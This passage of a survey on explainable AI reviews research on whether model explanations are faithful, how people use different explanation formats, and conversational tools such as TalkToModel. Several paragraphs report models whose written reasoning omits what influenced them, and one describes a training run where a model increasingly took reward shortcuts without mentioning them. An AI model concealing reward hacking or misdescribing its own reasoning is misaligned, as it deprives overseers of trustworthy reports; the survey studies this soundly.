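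Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) popularised a test of whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Before each question, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Their explanations usually looked sensible, but only one of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the team read mentioned the pattern.

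Later reasoning models, which are trained at length to work through problems before answering, do better on this test, but not well. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

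METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a more favourable result later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It repeated the test with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing, and the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. On this evidence, written reasoning is a good record of influences that take several steps to act on, but not of simple ones. This limits its value for loan applications, because the influences a regulator would worry about, such as a surname or a neighbourhood, take no working out.

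The test covers only the influences that someone thought to insert. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* also describes a measure called CC-SHAP, which leaves the prompt's content unchanged. It computes how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. Agreement is a good sign, but an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe how they affected it. For example, the words "not" and "good" in "The food was not good" could lead a model both to a negative label and to the explanation "the reviewer enjoyed the food".

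### Predicting answers to altered questions

The other test is a form of the counterfactual simulation described in the first section. An observer reads the language model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answers to altered versions of the question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. An observer would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading. In their 2023 experiments, explanations often led people to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations were no better at helping people predict the model's answers.

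The result needs a baseline, because an observer may predict well without any explanation. Suppose the observer correctly predicts the model's answers to 70% of the altered questions alone and 79% with the explanation. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured a normalized gain of this kind for 18 recent models on about 7,000 altered questions and found gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations of its answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

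These results are consistent with the poor performance on inserted hints, because the two tests detect different faults. For example, a language model might reject nearly all loan applicants with high debt, as well as anyone the branch manager has marked. If its explanations mention only debt, an observer will predict most of its decisions correctly, but the explanations will still fail a test for the influence of the manager's mark. A bank that wants to know how the system handles ordinary applications would care more about the prediction test, while an auditor looking for discrimination should care more about the test with inserted hints.

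Good predictions don't prove faithfulness either, as the earlier example of applicants living north of the river showed.

### Training models to describe themselves

Training may also help models describe their own decisions more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, for instance on how much natural light mattered compared with quiet. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that were related to the true weights but far from exact. Training on examples of accurate answers improved their reports, even about choices that this training had not covered.

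This comes close to a feature attribution in words, with a known right answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to report, among other things, which parts of an input had influenced an output. They took the right answers from interpretability methods that examine or alter a model's internals. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models, which agrees with the result on predictions above.

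Both approaches need correct answers to train on, but nobody knows the true weights of a real screening model. A bank could estimate some of them by changing the applications and querying the model again. Those estimates would already be an ordinary post-hoc explanation, so the bank would need to trust the explanation the model generates only for the weights it hadn't estimated.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write an answer and then a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the account depended only on honesty, and disclosing a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The accounts often included faults that the answers had concealed, and training made the accounts modestly more honest.

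Separating rewards matters because training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training also acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts to a high reward that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

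## Which formats people can use: the experiments

Only experiments with people can show which formats help, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### What an experiment can measure

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan officers should see Shapley values, an anchor or a written summary. It could give each format to a different group of officers and measure

- how often they correctly predict the model's decisions about new applicants (simulatability)
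- how often they notice that the model has made a mistake
- how often their own final decisions are right when they have the model's advice
- how long they take
- which format they say they like, trust or understand.

A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An officer who learns that the loan model ignores credit history at lower incomes can predict its decisions without knowing whether ignoring it is a mistake. An officer who accepts every recommendation will be as accurate as the model, however poor the explanation.

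In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured three of these outcomes separately. They trained a readable model of hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. The 42 participants studied plots of each feature's effect, practised on 16 cases, and then made their own predictions for new ones. Their predictions were off by an average of 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. Yet they correctly answered only 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of those about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). All the participants had the plots, so the experiment can't show how much these helped. Some participants probably relied on what they already knew, such as that few people cycle in strong winds.

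### Why people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help

Preference is the easiest outcome to measure, but people may like an explanation because it confirms what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP charts, and many felt the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One said of the top-ranked factor, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This agreement makes the charts plausible, but it doesn't show whether they were faithful to the model. The clinicians also liked the bars and colours, although several didn't understand the axis labels until someone explained them.

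People may also dislike an explanation because it takes effort, even when the effort is worthwhile. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on loan decisions. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them, while explanations based on feature weights did not improve accuracy. A bank that chose the format its loan officers found clearest could therefore choose a less useful one.

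*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who had to prescribe blood products before operations. Formats designed for clinicians scored higher than raw SHAP plots on acceptance, trust and usability. This matters to hospitals because doctors may ignore a tool they find unusable. But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right, and none of the three scores measures whether the prescriptions got better. If the clinician formats also gave medical reasons that a SHAP plot lacks, the doctors may have been responding to the extra information as well as the presentation.

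The same gap exists for explanations written by language models. According to Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026), earlier research shows that people generally find these narratives understandable, trustworthy and convincing, but less is known about how they affect the quality of decisions.

### The same decisions as a table, a tree or rules

To find out whether format matters in itself, researchers have to keep the information constant. The loan model's decisions fit into a table with eight rows, a tree with three splits, or two rules:

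- approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is low
- approve if income is at least 40,000 and history is clean.

The bank refuses everyone else. All three formats give the same eight decisions, but a reader looks up Anna differently in each. With the table, the reader finds her row; with the tree, they answer three questions in turn; and with the rules, they check that neither one covers her.

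In an early experiment, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked people to solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules, or oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and also voted them the easiest to use. Since tables, trees and if-then rules can all express the same decisions, comparing them is close to a test of format alone. Oblique rules differ in more than format because they require arithmetic. The advantage of tables can't hold at every size, since a full table for 20 yes/no features would need more than a million rows.

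Lage and colleagues studied complexity within a single format in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They varied how often conditions repeated the same variables and how many newly defined concepts a reader had to remember. New concepts hindered people more than repetition did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and subject areas. For the loan model, one could shorten the two rules to "approve if income is at least 40,000 and the record is sound", where a "sound record" means low debt or a clean history. This removes the repetition, but the reader has to remember what a sound record is. On this evidence the longer version may well be easier to use, which is a problem for methods such as MUSE that treat fewer conditions as an improvement.

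*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) varied both content and format. Members of the public and medical students received explanations as either a chart or text, from either SHAP or Occlusion-1, a simpler method that changes one feature at a time. Overall, participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was that Occlusion-1 as text beat SHAP as a chart. They concluded that people were mostly responding to the text. However, these two versions differ in content as well as format, and participants rated their own comprehension. The study therefore suggests that people like text better, but provides no evidence that text leads to better decisions.

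Robbemond's thesis measured how well people judged the credibility of statements with help from an AI system. People were more accurate with explanations than without them. Text and audio worked better than graphics alone, as did graphics combined with text or audio. Text and audio can carry exactly the same words, but a chart usually cannot, so graphics may have done worse partly because they left out information.

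### Weights, rules and examples

Most experiments compare explanations that differ in both form and content. Hase and Bansal compared five in 2020, using one neural network that classified film reviews and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The explanations were

- LIME weights for five features, with the model's predicted score
- an anchor
- a decision-boundary example, which changes the case step by step until the prediction flips
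- a prototype, meaning the most similar example that the model had learned, with the features that mattered to the match
- a combination of the other four.

Thirty-two students who had taken computer science or statistics completed 39 tests and gave more than 2,100 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again. The change in their accuracy is the estimated effect of the explanations.

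This design corrects faults in earlier experiments. The researchers kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because a LIME explanation that displays the model's score reveals the model's prediction. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that participants couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

Participants also had to predict every case. A test that lets people skip cases favours narrow rules. For example, Anna's anchor, "high debt and no clean history: refuse", covers two of the eight loan profiles. People who could skip the other six would score 100%, but people who had to toss a coin for them would average five correct out of eight, no better than predicting that the bank refuses everyone.

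The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
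| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for LIME's 11.3-point gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 figures in the table, we would also expect about one to reach significance by chance. Participants saw the same examples twice, so practice may account for part of any gain. The prototype method is also a model itself, so the people who used it were predicting a different model from everyone else.

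The null results are uncertain too, because most of the intervals extend about ten points in each direction. An anchor could have a useful effect that this experiment was too small to detect. The clearest lesson is that participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, although it didn't clearly improve accuracy for either type of data. This is a problem for the view, mentioned in the first section, that mixing formats gives the most powerful explanations.

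A more recent experiment also found a drawback to combining formats. Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025), in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, had 441 non-experts work on an uncertain task with advice from a classification algorithm. Numerical explanations gave measures such as the algorithm's certainty, while verbal ones resembled text a language model would write. Explanations improved reliance and accuracy. Numbers helped people spot uncertainty and errors, although people relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty would justify. Verbal explanations increased reliance, but also the risk of following wrong advice. Combining the two increased reliance further and made blind trust worse.

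The explanations differed in content as well as format, so this result does not show that words are more persuasive than numbers. A loan officer can use "80% certain" to judge how often the advice will be right, while "high debt and a blemished history" gives reasons for the advice. A test of format alone would compare "80% certain" with "likely to be right four times out of five". Still, an organization that adds a written explanation to a certainty score may increase over-reliance, whether because of the wording or the reasons.

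LIME's advantage on income records also comes from content, since a program could put the same weights into sentences. The evidence about format itself is more limited. For a small set of decisions, the bank could reasonably use a table and avoid inventing terms, but it has no comparable evidence for choosing between a chart and a paragraph.

### Effects on people's decisions

Loan officers usually have to make a good decision rather than predict the model's. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options with or without help. It excludes experiments in which people predict a model's outputs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hase and Bansal's results.

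Haag measures effects as standardized mean differences, which divide the difference in average accuracy between two groups by the typical spread among participants. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, based on 4,589 participants. They did better than people who got the advice alone by only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. If loan officers' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, these effects would be 5.2 and 0.9 points. The two comparisons draw on different sets of studies, so we can't simply subtract one effect from the other, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

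Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

The results by type of explanation, again compared with advice alone, were as follows.

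| Type | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the types were not significant, but the data are too limited to support Haag's conclusion that type does not systematically affect performance. The interval for counterfactuals and anchors includes both considerable harm and a benefit nearly twice the average for feature attributions. Grouping counterfactuals with anchors also combines explanations that answer opposite questions. The types differ mainly in content. A bar chart of weights and a sentence listing them both count as feature attributions, so the analysis can't show whether charts or sentences work better.

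A small average effect can hide large effects in particular jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which includes the X-ray experiment described earlier, Senoner and colleagues also tested heat-maps in a factory. Adding heat-maps to the AI's advice cut the workers' median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the advice alone. However, Haag cites an investment task in which explanations distorted how people weighed information and sometimes led to worse decisions.

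Haag attributes this variety to how well an explanation fits the mental work that a task requires. This seems plausible for heat-maps, which direct experts to a place they can inspect for themselves. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered Anna's score by 0.100 has nothing new to inspect. But fit is easy to claim after seeing the results, and few of the studies measured it. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average effect barely changed, to 0.10, so large benefits may be exceptions.

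Explanations seem more helpful in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear. It found that working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. But this result comes from comparing different studies, and those with explanations may also have used better AI or more suitable tasks. The same analysis found larger improvements where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. Haag largely avoids this confounding by comparing groups within the same study, so its smaller estimate is more credible.

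Explanations may also contain useful information that people fail to use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging the sentiment of reviews. All three types of explanation in the deception experiment improved people's decisions. The reanalysis also estimated that if people made full use of the information that explanations can draw out of the texts, their accuracy could rise by roughly 10% for deception and 15% for sentiment, compared with having only the AI's prediction. These figures are upper limits, and no one has shown that a better format would let people reach them, but they suggest that an explanation with a small effect may still contain useful information.

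### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

The evidence is thin partly because so few papers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting a human test, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people. Others had only compared their results with human labels, or argued that a method explainable by design needed no test.

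The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and nobody read the roughly 18,000 papers that did not match. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine tests out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which a much higher share, one in five, had involved users.

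Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others used students in place of pilots or doctors. Many asked only whether an explanation seemed explainable, or which of two was more explainable when one was obviously bad. These questions measure preference, so they would not have shown that counterfactuals were harder but more useful, as Cau and Spano found in their experiment.

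Researchers have put far more work into measures that need no participants than into experiments. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications on such measures and sorted them into 41 groups. It still regards experiments as the best test of whether explanations help people, but not of faithfulness, because people can't judge it from the explanation alone. The bank should therefore check its explanations against the model before testing whether officers make better decisions with them.

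## Explanations that answer follow-up questions: how they work

Most of the experiments so far gave people an explanation only once. With an iterative explanation, Anna can ask what else would get her the loan, and a program can run a new computation to answer her.

### What can change between rounds

"Interactive" covers very different amounts of control. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (which shares its main title with the paper by Arya and colleagues), separate interaction with the display from interaction with the explanation and with the model. Dividing the explanation into its question and its settings gives four things that a user's action can change:

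- The view. The user zooms in on a plot or sorts a list of weights, and the results behind it stay the same.
- The question. The user asks something new, so the software runs another method or looks at other cases.
- The explanation's settings. The question stays the same, but the user restricts the answer. Anna could ask for a counterfactual that leaves her debt alone. Someone explaining a photograph with LIME could merge patches so that they follow a dog's ear instead of the edges of coloured areas.
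- The model. The user disagrees with what the explanation shows, and the correction alters the model.

MUSE, described earlier, also lets users choose features, but they choose before the method runs.

Sokol and Flach think that a menu of charts makes the software interactive but doesn't make the explanation interactive. Their system, Glass-Box, explains decisions about ten fictional loan applicants and lets people change the settings by talking or typing. Asking "Why?" returns the shortest counterfactual, "Why despite?" returns one that avoids a named feature, and "Why given?" returns one that uses it. Repeating a question returns longer counterfactuals until there are none left.

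If Anna ruled out changing her debt, such a system would suggest a clean history, which would bring her score to 0.70. If she ruled out her history too, only income would remain, and a lower income would reduce her score to 0.10. The system would then have to report that no counterfactual exists. Glass-Box finds its answers by comparing the branches of a decision tree, so it explains a model that people could already read. For a black box, a search like DiCE could do the same with some features locked.

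Explanatory debugging aims to change the model. Sokol and Flach describe an email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues that shows which words counted for and against putting a message in a category. Users who disagree can adjust the words' weights. This is easy because the sorter is a naïve Bayes classifier, which in effect adds up one weight per word, so correcting the explanation also corrects the model. A neural network has no single weight for a word or for credit history. Its owner would have to change the training data, retrain the network and generate a new explanation to see whether the correction had worked.

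Such a correction can make earlier explanations false. Suppose a manager at the bank decides that a clean history should add 0.35 regardless of income. This would not change Anna's score of 0.35 or the effect of either change she could make. But the scores of applicants with the lower income, low debt and a clean history would rise from 0.30 to 0.65, and they would get the loan, so anything the bank had told them about their chances would be out of date.

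### The case for dialogue

Much of the argument for dialogue comes from Miller's 2019 review of how the social sciences understand explanation. Sokol and Flach single out its recommendations that explanations be contrastive, meaning that they account for one outcome rather than another, and that they take the form of a conversation. Someone explaining an illness would tell a medical student and a patient different things, and either listener could steer the conversation by asking questions. Software that takes questions can rely less on advance assumptions about what a user knows or wants.

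*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what goes wrong when a system only repeats its explanation. A student makes the same algebra mistake three times, and each time a tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation. Repeating the steps doesn't help because she is misreading which term to isolate. A human tutor would probably ask what she was thinking or try another approach.

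There is also evidence that practitioners want dialogue. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 regularly used explanation methods and had used ones like LIME and SHAP. Most liked seeing which features counted for or against an output, but 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four brought up dialogue themselves, and one more wanted it when asked. Twenty-three wanted the system to remember the context, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them.

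These are preferences, and the participants were mostly imagining a tool they had never used. As the last section showed, people can like explanations that don't help them. Some of the interviewees' wishes were also about things other than conversation. For example, twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and a static report could include that information.

The interviewees wanted to treat a model as "another colleague" whom they could question about a decision. The comparison is slightly misleading because a colleague can answer from memory, however imperfectly, while the loan model returns only scores. A separate program therefore has to work out what Anna is asking and which queries to the model would answer it.

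### How TalkToModel turns a question into an answer

Several of the same researchers then built such a program. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, designed it for any model that classifies tabular data. It works in five steps:

1. Build a grammar, which is a small formal language of permitted commands. There are commands to select cases, change feature values, get predictions, compute feature weights and find counterfactuals, among others. The grammar takes its feature names and values from the dataset, so a command cannot refer to a feature that isn't there.
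2. Translate the user's sentence into a command with a language model. The team trained the model for each dataset on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of sentences and commands, which a program generated from templates. When it writes a command, it can only choose words that the grammar allows next.
3. Fill in what the sentence leaves out. One operation retrieves the last selection of cases and another retrieves the last thing done to them, so a user can write "what if they were twenty years older?"
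4. Run the command on the black box and the data.
5. Insert the results into a fixed template.

Feature weights need one more choice, because LIME and SHAP can rank features differently. Unless the user names a method, TalkToModel runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME with different kernel widths, then keeps the explanation that does best on a test of faithfulness. For each explanation, the test randomly alters the k highest-ranked features N times and measures how much the output moves:

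score = Σₖ (1/N) Σₙ | f(x) − f(x with the top k features altered) |

The outer sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features, rounded down. Anna has three features, so only the top-ranked one counts. LIME with a narrow kernel ranks her credit history first, while SHAP ranks her income first. For yes/no features, the test draws a random value from the data in 30% of trials, and half of those draws leave the value unchanged, so the value changes in 15% of trials. Credit history therefore scores 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525 and income scores 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Because credit history scores higher, TalkToModel would show Anna LIME's weights.

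Shapley values compare an applicant with an average applicant. If Anna wanted that comparison, TalkToModel would have discarded it without telling her. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed could at least see that their methods disagreed.

### Three questions from Anna

Suppose Anna puts three questions to a system like this. The table shows what it would have to run for each.

| Question | Computation | Result | Scope | Format |
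|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me? | feature weights for Anna | history 0.35, income 0.25, debt 0.20 | one applicant | weights |
| What if my debt were low? | new score for Anna with low debt | 0.55, approved | one applicant | changed case |
| Would that work for anyone? | new scores for all profiles with low debt | no, people with the lower income reach at most 0.30 | all applicants | rule with a condition on income |

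The first two questions are about the same applicant, but the format of the explanation switches from weights to a changed case. The weights don't include the cut-off, so Anna couldn't have worked out from them alone whether low debt would be enough.

The third question widens the scope from Anna to all applicants. To answer it, the system has to keep the change she asked about but drop the restriction to her case. If it kept both, it would repeat the second computation and reply that low debt leads to an approval with a score of 0.55. That result would be correct for Anna, but she would wrongly take it to apply to other applicants.

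For a group of cases, TalkToModel typically reports the share with each outcome, which doesn't show who benefits from a change. If everyone had low debt, the share of approved profiles would rise from 37.5% to 50%, but only the decision on Anna's profile would change. Applicants with the higher income and a clean history already get the loan, and those with the lower income don't get it either way. To find that out, Anna would have to ask another question, or the system would have to look for a rule without being asked.

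### How well TalkToModel worked

To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had crowdworkers reword them. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the right command exactly. The best language model's accuracy was 76.8% on diabetes data, 66.4% on the COMPAS re-arrest data and 63.5% on German credit data. Later papers quote 76.8% as TalkToModel's accuracy, but that figure covers only the diabetes data. Accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 51.2% on questions that combined operations in ways the training examples had not.

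The team also compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each interface, and could also choose "could not determine".

| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Specialists, dashboard | Specialists, TalkToModel |
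|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those completed | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

Health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions are counted as wrong. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 with the dashboard. Only 53.8% of the specialists said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, although they had made no mistakes with it. One of them preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusions.

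This is a large advantage, but mainly for looking things up. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. With the dashboard, nearly half of the health workers' mistakes came from two questions about the top features for individual patients, which required them to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, while with TalkToModel they could just ask. The study did not test whether people could predict the model's outputs, notice its errors or make better decisions. The questions also matched what TalkToModel can do, and real users may ask for things outside that range.

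### A language model that never sees the results

Newer systems use function calling. Developers give a general-purpose language model a list of functions, with each one's description and required inputs, and the model selects which to run. These systems don't need a grammar or a language model trained for each dataset.

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) used it to explain forecasts of a building's energy consumption. The best of four language models chose the right functions with the right inputs for up to 94% of 100 test questions. This is not directly comparable with TalkToModel's 76.8%, because the questions, functions and language models were all different. Three energy experts then tried the assistant and a dashboard, and all three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use. They got all 15 answers right with the assistant and 14 of 15 (93%) with the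 dashboard. But they used the dashboard first, so they had already had some practice when they got to the assistant.

A later version by Barbu and colleagues explains a model that predicts heart disease, and doesn't send any results to the language model. The language model returns a list of functions to run and a sentence about what it is going to do. The hospital's own software runs the functions and displays the results in templates. As a result, patient records and explanations never reach the company that provides the language model, and the language model can't misquote the numbers in them.

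The language model can still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient. On a harder test of 343 requests, the best of six models got both the functions and their inputs right 89.8% of the time. The model later used in the user study scored 86.9%, but got only two of 15 right when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation. When users forgot to say which patient they meant, two of the other models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying them, so the templates would display an accurate explanation for the wrong patient.

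Hiding the results from the language model also limits the conversation. It receives the user's earlier requests and the functions it chose, but not what the user saw on the screen. If the bank's system showed Anna several counterfactuals and she asked about "the second one", the language model could not identify which change she meant.

### Five people and a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared the heart disease assistant with a dashboard that used the same model and explanation methods. They recruited ten people with a background in healthcare or public health and excluded five whose questionnaires suggested they had used AI or otherwise participated dishonestly for the payment. The other five answered six questions with each interface.

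The clearest difference came when the five were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of them gave the top feature for that patient when using the assistant, but all five gave the top feature for the whole model when using the dashboard, which shows explanations for the patient and for the whole model in neighbouring panels. A conversation can prevent this kind of confusion about scope because the question names the patient.

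But if the interface made no difference and each of those four people was equally likely to do better with either one, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four did better with the same one. The questions also concerned different patients, and nobody supervised the participants. The ratings are just as uncertain. The median participant rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and understanding, but no higher for trust or likelihood of future use. All three people the team interviewed wanted the two interfaces combined. The study had only five participants, so it can do little more than guide improvements to the design, which is how the team treats it.

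When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat, instead of the decision tree. No one else made this mistake, but someone who thinks the chatbot is diagnosing patients may trust a diagnosis because the conversation is fluent.

### Letting the language model read the results

*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's grammar and templates with a language model that chooses from 11 functions, reads the results and writes the reply itself. It keeps the same explanation methods. Thirty members of the public used both versions to answer questions about the diabetes model. With the new version, they got 92.1% right, compared with 59.0% with the original, and needed about half as many messages per correct answer.

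The original TalkToModel scored much lower here than in the study by Slack and colleagues. The participants and questions were different, but one likely reason is that some of the new questions were designed to take several rounds. In one example, TalkToModel lost track of what "it" referred to and gave the wrong answer. Remembering the last selection and operation is apparently not enough to answer many ordinary follow-ups.

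However, replies can now contain mistakes that a template would prevent. In separate tests, 6.4% of the replies about a sentiment model and 8.5% of those about a heart-rate model contained something that the results did not support. A bank could reduce this risk by letting the language model read the results but using a template to print the numbers beside its reply.

A longer conversation also gives the language model more details to use in plausible but false explanations. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that justifies a recommendation by pointing out that the user is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The user had mentioned both, but can't tell whether they influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant added them afterwards. A reply to Anna could use one of her earlier remarks in the same way.

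### When a question goes beyond the explanation

Even a correct answer to a follow-up question can leave an earlier misunderstanding in place. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model for credit card limits. Participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but rarely noticed when the explanation could not answer a question. For instance, seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were those that mattered most to the original decision.

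The participants then got all three types of explanation at once, followed by a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable method. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. One person still inferred importance from a counterfactual after seeing the actual weights, because they hadn't been told that a counterfactual doesn't measure importance.

Xuan and colleagues therefore added a check to the chatbot. For each type of explanation, they wrote down its purpose, how it works and what people cannot conclude from it. When the user asks a question, the system

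1. identifies what the user wants to know
2. checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it
3. if not, says why not
4. runs a method that can answer it and explains why that method is suitable.

If Anna were looking at her Shapley values and asked how much a clean history would add to her score, the system would explain why she can't get the answer from those values, then query the model and report the gain of 0.35. In an experiment with 316 people, those who had used the system became better at recognizing questions that can't be answered from an explanation. The system depends on someone having correctly written down the limits of each method.

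### Loops that an agent runs by itself

An agent, meaning a language model that plans and carries out several steps on its own, can also revise an explanation without a person asking a question. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this with a random forest that predicted rice yields on a Japanese farm. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for farmers from a plot of SHAP values. In each of ten further rounds, it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for more analyses, and rewrote the advice using the results.

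Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 without knowing their order. The average rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early improvement came largely from added detail. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the one after three rounds gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later versions became long-winded and added advice about costs, although the data contained no costs. Scores from 14 language models also peaked early, after four rounds, but were still higher for the last version than for the first.

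These scores measure the quality of the advice, not its faithfulness to the random forest. The SHAP values never changed, and the additional analyses examined the farm's data rather than the forest's behaviour. A water depth that came from those analyses might be good advice even if it had no effect on the forest's predictions. The result also comes from a single series of revisions, so the best stopping point could differ elsewhere.

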